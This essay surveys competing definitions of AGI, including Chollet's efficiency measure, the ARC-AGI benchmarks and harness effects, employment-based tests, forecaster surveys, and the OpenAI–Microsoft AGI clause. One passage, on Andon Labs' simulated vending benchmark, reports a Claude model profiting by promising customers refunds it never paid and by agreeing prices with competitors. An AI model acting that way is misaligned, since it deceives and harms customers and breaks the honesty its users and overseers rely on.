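Two systems that reach the same skill at a new game would tie on a leaderboard, even if one took 20 rounds to get there and the other took a million.

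To apply the formula, suppose the shortest program that plays the game well is 1,000 bits long, and both systems start with 200 bits of relevant information. Chollet measures priors and experience as fractions of that program's length, so both systems have priors of 0.2. Each round contains 40 bits of useful information. The fast learner absorbs all of it, so its experience over 20 rounds is 20 × 40 = 800 bits, or 0.8. The slow learner absorbs less than a thousandth of a bit per round, so almost all 40 bits are still new to it in the next round. Its experience over a million rounds is about 40 million bits, or 40,000.

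If value and skill are both 1 and generalisation difficulty is 0.5, the fast learner scores 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5. The slow learner scores 0.5 ÷ 40,000.2, or about 0.0000125.

A third system has the entire winning strategy programmed in by its developer. It has priors of 1 and needs no experience, so the bottom of the fraction is again 1. Chollet measures generalisation difficulty relative to what a system starts with, and this one already contains the answer, so it has nothing left to generalise. Its difficulty and score are therefore both 0, whereas it would tie with the fast learner if the difficulty were the same for both.

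Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on the length of the shortest possible program. Chollet didn't claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. That doubt seems justified. A surgeon who took twice as long as her classmates to qualify may be the one everybody wants for their operation, and an employer usually cares more about what a system can do than how little practice it needed.

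Chollet also set no threshold for AGI, since he regarded general intelligence as a matter of degree. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run his benchmarks, does set one. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition combines Shanahan's emphasis on breadth with Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, and measures both against humans.

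### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. In another, the test-taker fills in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker gets three attempts to produce a grid of the right size with every cell correct.

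Every puzzle has a different rule, so practising on one shouldn't help much with the next. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that neither a system nor its developers could see them beforehand. He also tried to give people and machines the same prior knowledge. The puzzles use only ideas that psychologists think humans have from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They avoid words and even arrows, because people have to learn what these mean.

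These precautions didn't entirely work. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of grid operations that its developer had written by hand. This is close to the kind of developer-supplied skill Chollet had wanted to exclude. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on a similar hidden set, and 87.5 per cent with much more computing power.

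ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more complex puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and the best entry scored 24 per cent. Many entrants used a refinement loop, in which a system tries a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly checks and revises it. Such a system learns partly during the test, which is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure.

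### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based video games, one of which is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Unlike a static puzzle, which supplies all the information at once, a game requires the player to decide what to try in order to learn something.

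ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It scores a machine on each level by comparing the number of actions it takes with the median among the people who finished. The score therefore partly measures experience, one of the terms in Chollet's formula. The human standard is higher than it may look, because the median excludes people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

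When the benchmark came out, every leading system scored below 1 per cent, as Buntz recalls in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). Scores rose quickly over the next few months.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 with more computing | 87.5% |
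| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| Early 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% |

Scores on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because a score on the first two is the share of puzzles solved, while a score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how few actions the system took.

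### One model, two scores

The same model, with the same parameters, produced both September scores. The scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests.

OpenAI had looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

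ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. With the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a reason to distrust the higher score. The headline goes too far, because the second harness supplied no knowledge of the games. It only let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the human testers could. For a comparison with people, 99.9 per cent is probably the fairer figure. ARC Prize's reasons for keeping the standard harness are also sensible. It gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

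So a definition of AGI has to specify what "the system" includes. If it means the model alone, there may be no single answer to how well Astra learns, because a model can't play a game without some software around it. It makes more sense to judge the model and its harness together, as long as the tester reports both and checks that the harness doesn't contain the answers.

### What 99.9 per cent leaves out

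Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels when run at its highest reasoning setting with its reasoning preserved. ARC Prize found that once leading models had worked out the rules of a game, they generally played about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

This is strong evidence that Astra can learn some new tasks from very little experience. But Chollet's formula also counts priors, and nobody knows how much of Astra's training was relevant to these games. It may have read thousands of descriptions of mazes, switches and patrolling guards. People have played games too, so Astra doesn't necessarily have the advantage in priors, but the benchmark can't measure priors for Astra or for people.

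Efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. Astra used fewer moves than people but far more money. Its 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Chollet had noted in 2019 that his formula could also include computing, time or energy, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI doesn't specify which of these matter.

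ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and warned when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Running a school, for example, involves conflicting aims and people who change their minds. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

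In 2024 Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a reasonable answer to the possible objection that ARC Prize will always find a harder test, because it sets a real stopping point, although that point depends on how inventive the test designers are. His criterion also limits which new tests can count. ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate AI that improves itself, but ordinary people can't build better AI systems either, so failing such a test wouldn't show that a machine fell short of them.

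### Does learning have to last?

Astra learned each game without any change to its parameters. Researchers disagree about whether this in-context learning is the kind of learning a definition of AGI should require. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig counted it as such in 2023, when they argued that LLMs were already general.

Chollet's definition seems to count it too, since the definition doesn't require lasting memory. In his formal set-up, a system starts every task from the same state. He chose this for simplicity and noted that the definition could be extended to lifelong learning. An LLM's parameters would count as priors and the contents of its prompt as experience.

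One objection is that examples in a prompt may only remind a model of something it already knows. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues gave LLMs examples with randomly chosen answers, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative regardless of what they said. On many tasks the models did almost as well as with correct examples. They were apparently using the examples to recognise the kind of task rather than to learn how to do it. Later experiments found that larger models could follow examples that contradicted what they had learned in training. ARC-AGI-3 is even better evidence of learning, because Astra had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games for itself.

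The other objection is harder to answer. In-context learning disappears when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes were, nobody would learn to play. A model can keep notes in files, which work well for facts, such as which client hates phone calls, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The gap between Astra's two scores supports this, because its notes were detailed and precise but evidently omitted much of what it had worked out.

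The case of Henry Molaison makes it harder to say that lasting learning is essential to intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but his IQ stayed above average. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence. He could still draw on what he had learned before the operation, much as an LLM draws on its training, but he couldn't have trained as a lawyer.

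Shanahan's definition is stricter here, because the tasks people can learn include law, surgery and the violin, which take years. A machine would need some way to keep and use years of experience, though this might not require lasting changes to its parameters. An LLM that picks up new games very well but remembers nothing the next day could be very intelligent by Chollet's definition and still not be an AGI by Shanahan's. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later scored long-term memory separately, which at least makes this weakness visible.

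### An artificial scientist

In a 2025 overview of AGI research, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also defined intelligence as adaptation, and described AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to decide what is worth finding out, design experiments and learn what causes what, usually with too little time and money. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this, since players experiment to discover the rules of its games. But the designers have already chosen the problem and made sure it can be solved.

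"Artificial scientist" is either too demanding or rather vague as a definition. Most people couldn't do a physicist's job, so a machine could match them at everything else and still not qualify. If the term also covers a toddler who repeatedly drops a spoon to see what happens, it includes nearly everyone but doesn't specify how good the science has to be.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much more specific test. As The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. This test fits Chollet's definition well because it limits the system's priors to what people knew at a given date and sets a problem whose solution goes far beyond them.

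The test is fair in one important way, because the necessary material already existed. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. But the test would be difficult to run properly. Developers now train LLMs on far more text than exists from before 1911, and a single later footnote could give away the answer. The developers also know the theory, so they might unintentionally steer the system towards it through their choice of problems.

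Success would be strong evidence that a machine can discover something new, though it wouldn't show that the machine could also learn to run a restaurant. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a machine's failure would be very weak evidence that it hadn't reached human level.

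## Doing people's jobs: economic definitions

Some researchers have defined general intelligence by paid work, which most adults can do, though hardly any could pass Hassabis's test. Work has practical advantages over a test that researchers invent, because governments already keep lists of occupations, employers know roughly what acceptable work looks like, and a wage shows that somebody wants the work done. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do "any work a man can do", and Gubrud defined AGI partly by the people it could replace, but neither proposed a way to measure how much of that work a machine could do. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed one in 2005.

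### Nilsson's employment test

In the magazine article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test." To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, which includes financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher and roofer's helper. In a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) put the full list at more than 1,500. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of them. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all those jobs.

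At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly physical, so a system without a body could score at most 14 out of 22, or 64 per cent. AI systems in 2026 can do much of what a proofreader, a paralegal or a programmer does, but they can't do a roofer's physical work.

The score also depends on whether the tester counts occupations, workers or wages. The United States has about 1,500 geographers and more than three million retail salespeople, but each occupation is a single entry on Nilsson's list, so automating either would raise the score by the same amount. If the tester counted workers, automating retail sales would raise the score about 2,000 times as much as automating geography. Counting wages would give a different ratio.

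"Acceptably" sets a different standard from most definitions of AGI, because it depends on what an employer will tolerate rather than on how well people do the job. A machine could be worse than the typical receptionist and still be acceptable.

Nilsson first wrote of machines performing jobs, but later in the article he relaxed this requirement. MIRI notes that he decided a tester need only show that people are able to automate a job, whether or not anyone has done so. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did.

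### One teachable system

Fifteen hundred separate programs, each built for one job, would together get full marks on the employment test. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, his history of the field, Nilsson (2010) later wrote that human-level AI implies at least knowing how to build artifacts that can do what people now get paid to do. This wording also doesn't require any single artifact to do more than one job.

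But he argued against building them one by one. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote his case for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. Such a system would start with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

One of Nilsson's reasons comes from a challenge he set in 1996, to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. He didn't think its builders could foresee every request, so the robot would have to learn some tasks from the people in the building. Most jobs also include tasks that a program's builders might not foresee. A program written to be a receptionist might handle visitors and phone calls perfectly but be useless when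 a pipe bursts.

He also wanted what he called "habile" systems, which learn to use specialised software as people do. A habile system needn't contain the tax code if it can learn to use a tax program. LLMs that run calculators and search databases already work partly this way.

Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal because they thought human intelligence too varied to measure in fine detail. They contrasted this goal with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have required substantial reprogramming, which they compared to brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

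Nilsson's test measures how much machines can do collectively, using the fraction of jobs they can perform. It does not measure teachability, which he thought would make an individual machine general.

The researchers Pat Hayes and Ken Ford rejected human-level AI as a goal, partly because "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson answered that AI may still be cheaper than people, and that this would keep researchers trying to automate whatever work employers now pay people to do. He also thought people would go on building models of the mind to understand it.

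### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of when AI will reach human level need a definition short enough to fit in a question. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013. To avoid the associations of existing terms, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. They got 170 replies from four groups, including people at two AI conferences and some of the most cited researchers in the field. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of such a machine by 2040.

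Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term in a 2016 survey but used it to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had required only that a machine do most professions at least as well as a typical person, and had set no condition on cost. A system that matched the typical worker in 60 per cent of professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of Grace's. Plotting the two surveys on one graph therefore compares forecasts of different events.

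Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They randomly gave some respondents the question about high-level machine intelligence and others a question about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Some respondents estimated the chance that the event would happen by certain years, and others estimated the years by which that chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

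| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These gaps are hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar.

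*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question's wording doesn't support this explanation, because respondents were told to consider feasibility and not adoption, though some may have ignored the instruction. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. A machine that does "every task" is harder to imagine after picturing it as a surgeon than when thinking about it in the abstract.

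Asking for years rather than probabilities moved the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stayed the same. The 69-year gap between definitions is several times larger. At least some of the experts' uncertainty about AGI seems to come from uncertainty about what the question describes.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a poll on a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, said 2047. The milestone is easier than Grace's in one way, because it leaves out physical work. The assumption also pulls the dates earlier, because it rules out later dates and the possibility that the milestone never comes.

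### The OpenAI charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Judged by the five choices, this is a capability criterion with a single threshold, but nearly all its terms are open to interpretation.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a chatbot that only answers questions, however good its answers are. The charter doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. A junior lawyer is still doing a lawyer's work even if a partner reviews every letter, and a system that runs unattended for a week and then needs a person to approve one payment is probably autonomous enough. "Systems" is also plural, so the definition, like Nilsson's test, doesn't rule out a collection of specialists.

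"Outperform" leaves open which humans the AI must beat, and at what. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adopts a similar definition but accepts work "at or above human level", so a tie counts, whereas under the charter it doesn't. Price is a harder problem. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys, imagines AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If the measure is quality, the AI hasn't outperformed the hairdressers, even though it has replaced them all. If the measure is what customers choose, many existing machines have already outperformed people, since shoppers mostly prefer a cheap factory-made jumper to an expensive hand-knitted one.

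"Most" presumably means more than half, but half of the tasks is very different from half of the jobs. Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks, and a system can do 95 per cent of all tasks, with the failures scattered at random. The chance that it can do all 20 tasks in a given job is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so it can do only about a third of the jobs. Counting by wages would favour a system without a body, because office work tends to pay better than cleaning or packing.

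"Economically valuable work" could mean only work that somebody pays for, or it could include unpaid work that is valuable to the economy, such as raising one's own children. The phrase also needs a date, because the work people will pay for in 2040 won't be the same as the work they paid for in 2018.

None of this matters much in a mission statement, where readers need only a rough idea of what the company is trying to build, but it mattered a great deal once money depended on the definition.

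### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The programmer Simon Willison traces the phrase's later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. According to OpenAI's website, the company's nonprofit board would decide whether that had happened.

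In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors could claim.

Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it is not a reliable sign of AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising, and its search engine is not considered an AGI. If five companies built machines that could do any job, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much money, and the gains would go to their customers. The condition was also harder to check than it looks, because it concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would still have had to forecast what a system could earn.

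A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

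Other terms no longer depended on a declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which, unlike intelligence, both companies could measure.

A panel prevents one side from declaring victory on its own. But it can't make the definition clearer, and experts who disagree about what AGI is would probably disagree on the panel too.

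In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. But the terms that Microsoft announced in April, which still stand in late 2026, don't mention AGI and use calendar dates instead. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI makes its payments through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from those words that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

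### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a more direct use of money in 2023. He thought AGI was too distant and vague to be a useful goal, and that people should watch for an earlier stage, "artificial capable intelligence", when AI can achieve complex goals in the real world with very little oversight.

Suleyman's test is to give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find out what people want to buy, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer, arrange delivery and run the advertising. A person could open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI would do the rest. Suleyman thought an AI that could pass the test might be as little as two years away.

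This tests much more than Turing's five minutes of typing, because the AI has to carry out a plan over months, even when suppliers let it down. But it is a poor measure of human-level ability, since most people given $100,000 would fail too. Luck also matters a lot. If 1,000 AIs each launched a product with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a hit, about 100 would pass, and the public would probably hear mostly about those. The result would be more informative if the tester fixed the number of attempts beforehand and reported them all. The tester would also have to check how the money was made, because a successful fraud would otherwise pass.

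The best-known attempts have been far smaller. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a little shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and took orders, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. In a second trial later that year, newer models did better, and the shop mostly stopped losing money.

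Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, sixteen times its starting money and well above the tenfold return that Suleyman asked for. It did this partly by promising customers refunds that it didn't pay and by agreeing on prices with competitors. A simulation can't show what would have happened when real customers complained, and turning $500 into $8,000 doesn't require a factory or a warehouse.

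### A job the machine may not take

A system could check prescriptions and advise customers better than almost any pharmacist, at a tenth of the cost, and still go unused. This would happen if the law required a licensed human to approve every prescription and pharmacies therefore kept all their pharmacists. Definitions of AGI differ on whether this job would count towards it.

| Definition | Does the job count? | Reason |
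|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Yes | The ability to automate the job is enough |
| Müller and Bostrom | Yes | The system does the job at least as well as a typical pharmacist |
| Grace and colleagues | Yes | It is better and cheaper, and adoption doesn't matter |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably | It outperforms people, unless required approval makes it less than "highly autonomous" |
| The reported $100 billion condition | Unclear | An unlawful service earns nothing, but the system might still have the "ability" to earn |
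| Suleyman's test | No verdict | It concerns one online business, and people may sign the documents |

The first three give the more sensible answer, because repealing the law would not make the system more intelligent. Morris and colleagues later generalized this into the principle that a definition should concern what a system can do, not whether anyone has put it to use.

The principle is hard to apply because law is rarely the only obstacle. Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have printed automatic diagnoses for decades, and doctors still check them. Nilsson cites a review of one device in which two cardiologists together had to correct 7.8 per cent of its heart-rhythm readings among 3,954 patients. A company that says only regulation keeps its product out of hospitals may be right, but there is less evidence to test that claim while the product stays out.

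Custom is an even harder problem. Nilsson's list includes marriage counsellors. Some couples may refuse to confide in a machine, and if trust is part of what makes counselling work, the machine is worse at the job. Grace deals with this by telling respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. That advantage is easy enough to set aside for a juror, but nobody can say exactly how much of a counsellor's, priest's or nurse's job would be left without it.

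### What employment figures can't measure

Judging AI's abilities by how many people have lost their jobs to it, instead of by testing, can overstate or understate them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A system can therefore eliminate a job that it couldn't do. Streaming, for example, put an end to most video shops, although no streaming service can restock a shelf or notice that a customer looks lost.

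The opposite mistake comes from what economists call comparative advantage, which can keep a person employed even when a machine is better at every task. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 20 contracts or answer 200 letters, while a clerk can draft one contract or answer 20 letters. The machine is far better at both, but in each hour it spends on letters it could have drafted 20 contracts. If machine time is scarce, the firm does best to leave the letters to the clerk.

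The Foresight Institute uses this argument to suggest that people could keep working alongside machines that were better at everything. The argument holds only while machine time is expensive. The machine does an hour of the clerk's work in six minutes, and once those six minutes cost less than the lowest hourly wage the clerk can live on, the firm has no reason to keep the clerk. Employment therefore depends on the price and supply of machines as well as on their ability.

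### Unpaid abilities and a moving market

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that OpenAI's definition reduces scientific and social questions to "purely economic metrics". They think incentives led people to adopt this goal without enough scientific or social justification. They are right that pay is a strange guide to intelligence. Cooking dinner counts as economically valuable work in a restaurant but may not at home, although it takes much the same skills.

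That example also limits the objection, because some people are paid for most of the things that others do for nothing, including minding children, listening to the lonely and settling arguments. A machine that could do every paid job would therefore have nearly every ordinary human ability. The objection is stronger against definitions that require only "most" paid work, since a system could do 51 per cent of paid work, measured by wages, and still be unable to comfort a child.

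Economic definitions also exclude minds that most people would call general. A bright twelve-year-old couldn't do most jobs, and so wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition. Nilsson's idea of a teachable system and Shanahan's definition both include anyone who could learn to do those jobs.

Another difficulty is that the job market changes in response to machines. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2 per cent are. Machines outperform people at much of the work people did in 1900, but nobody considers those machines close to AGI. People moved into work that machines couldn't do, and that work came to make up most of the economy. If this continues, "most economically valuable work" will always consist largely of what AI is still bad at.

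AI can also change the price of the work it does. If an AI answers tax questions for a penny each, the market value of answering one falls towards a penny, and this work becomes a smaller share of all valuable work just as AI becomes good at it. If value is measured at current prices, AI could keep improving without getting closer to doing "most" valuable work.

Fixing the date solves much of this problem. A tester could take the occupations and wages of 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, and measure how much of that work a system can do. The standard would then stay the same, but it would become outdated. A machine that had mastered every job of 2018 might be unable to learn a job that first appeared in 2030, whereas Nilsson's teachable system would have to do the old jobs and learn the new one.

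### The case for measuring value

Defenders of economic definitions can reply that every other standard has worse problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* prefers its definition because it is based on measurable task performance. Researchers who write a benchmark choose its tasks, often favouring those that are easy to mark, whereas thousands of employers and customers decide what work is worth paying for. A score on coloured-grid puzzles would also do little to help a finance minister predict how AI will affect tax revenue.

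Testers can measure how well machines do paid work without waiting for anyone to lose a job, by giving people and machines the same assignment and asking judges to compare the results. OpenAI did this in September 2025 with GDPval, a set of tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. Graders who didn't know which was which rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's about 48 per cent of the time. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects such as product animations and building designs. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them.

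Models have improved a great deal since then, but the comparison is still useful. Both tests compared AI with professionals on paid work that a person can do at a computer, and the scores differed by a factor of nearly twenty. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and most of the necessary files. The freelance projects were generally longer and messier, and a client had to be able to use the finished product. As the defenders say, value can be measured, but only for a particular piece of work, and somebody still has to choose which pieces represent the whole economy.

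## Lists of concrete tasks: from Wozniak's coffee test to Marcus's five challenges

Some people, rather than trying to represent the whole economy, have picked a few tasks so different that a machine able to do them would presumably have to be general. Marvin Minsky came close to this in 1970, when he predicted, according to Scientific American, that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." He gave no rules for deciding whether a machine had played office politics well enough, but later lists were more careful about this.

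### The coffee test

The coffee test usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak began as a prediction he made in a July 2007 interview, though some people date it to 2010. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from a few days after the interview, quotes him as saying that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Wozniak thought people spend ten or twenty years learning what the task takes, such as opening doors, turning back after a wrong turn and recognising a coffee machine, and he didn't think anyone could program all that. The blogger replied that a machine needn't learn as a person does, citing Deep Blue, whose programmers had done the learning themselves and put the results into the program.

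In October 2009 a participant at an AGI workshop turned Wozniak's remark into a test, described in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. A robot knocks at the door of an ordinary home and explains itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics. It then has to find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

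The coffee test was meant to expose machines that work only when someone sets up the problem for them. Adams and colleagues, who adopted it, wrote that the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. For example, it might have knocked at the wrong door, or the coffee pot might be missing its lid, which matters for a percolator but not for a drip pot. They thought a ten-year-old could pass in most homes after a week's practice.

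The proposer also addressed the blogger's point about programming, arguing that writing instructions for every kitchen would cost more than building a coffee maker into the robot, so the only economical approach would be a robot that learns household chores in general. That is plausible for a university laboratory, but a company that hoped to sell ten million coffee robots might pay for the narrow solution anyway.

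Wozniak later became more hopeful. Assembly Magazine reports that he expected humanoid robots to become common in homes, and that he challenged inventors to build one that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee.

### The robot student

In 2012 Goertzel proposed that a robot would be an AGI once it could enrol at a university, take classes the way people do, and get a degree. This covers abilities that Wozniak's coffee test doesn't, such as learning from teachers over several years and building on earlier courses.

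The robot Bina48 shows that the wording may guarantee little. Axios' *This robot went to college* reports that it took and passed a 16-week course in the philosophy of love at a university in California, alongside 31 human classmates. The lecturer had worked with its developers to prepare it. This was only one course, but a university could presumably grant a degree on similarly accommodating terms.

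LLMs have a different advantage because they have already been trained on most of the syllabus before the first lecture. A degree certifies what a student knows at the end, so an LLM could earn one by writing good essays for three years without learning anything from the teaching. To test learning, the university would have to teach something new or measure what the student knew on arrival.

In 2013 MIRI listed the coffee test as probably easier than the robot student test. The order of difficulty has turned out closer to the reverse, since LLMs can do much of the written work for a degree, while most robots still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

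### Flexible, general and reliable

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet against him and defined AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Legg said he was happy with this definition.

"Flexible and general" is close to what Shanahan had already asked for. Resourcefulness is the ability to manage without the usual means, as when a cook with no rolling pin uses a wine bottle. Reliability was the more important addition, because Legg's informal definition covers the tasks people can typically do but doesn't specify how often a machine has to succeed at them. If a bookkeeping program invents one invoice in fifty, someone has to check every invoice.

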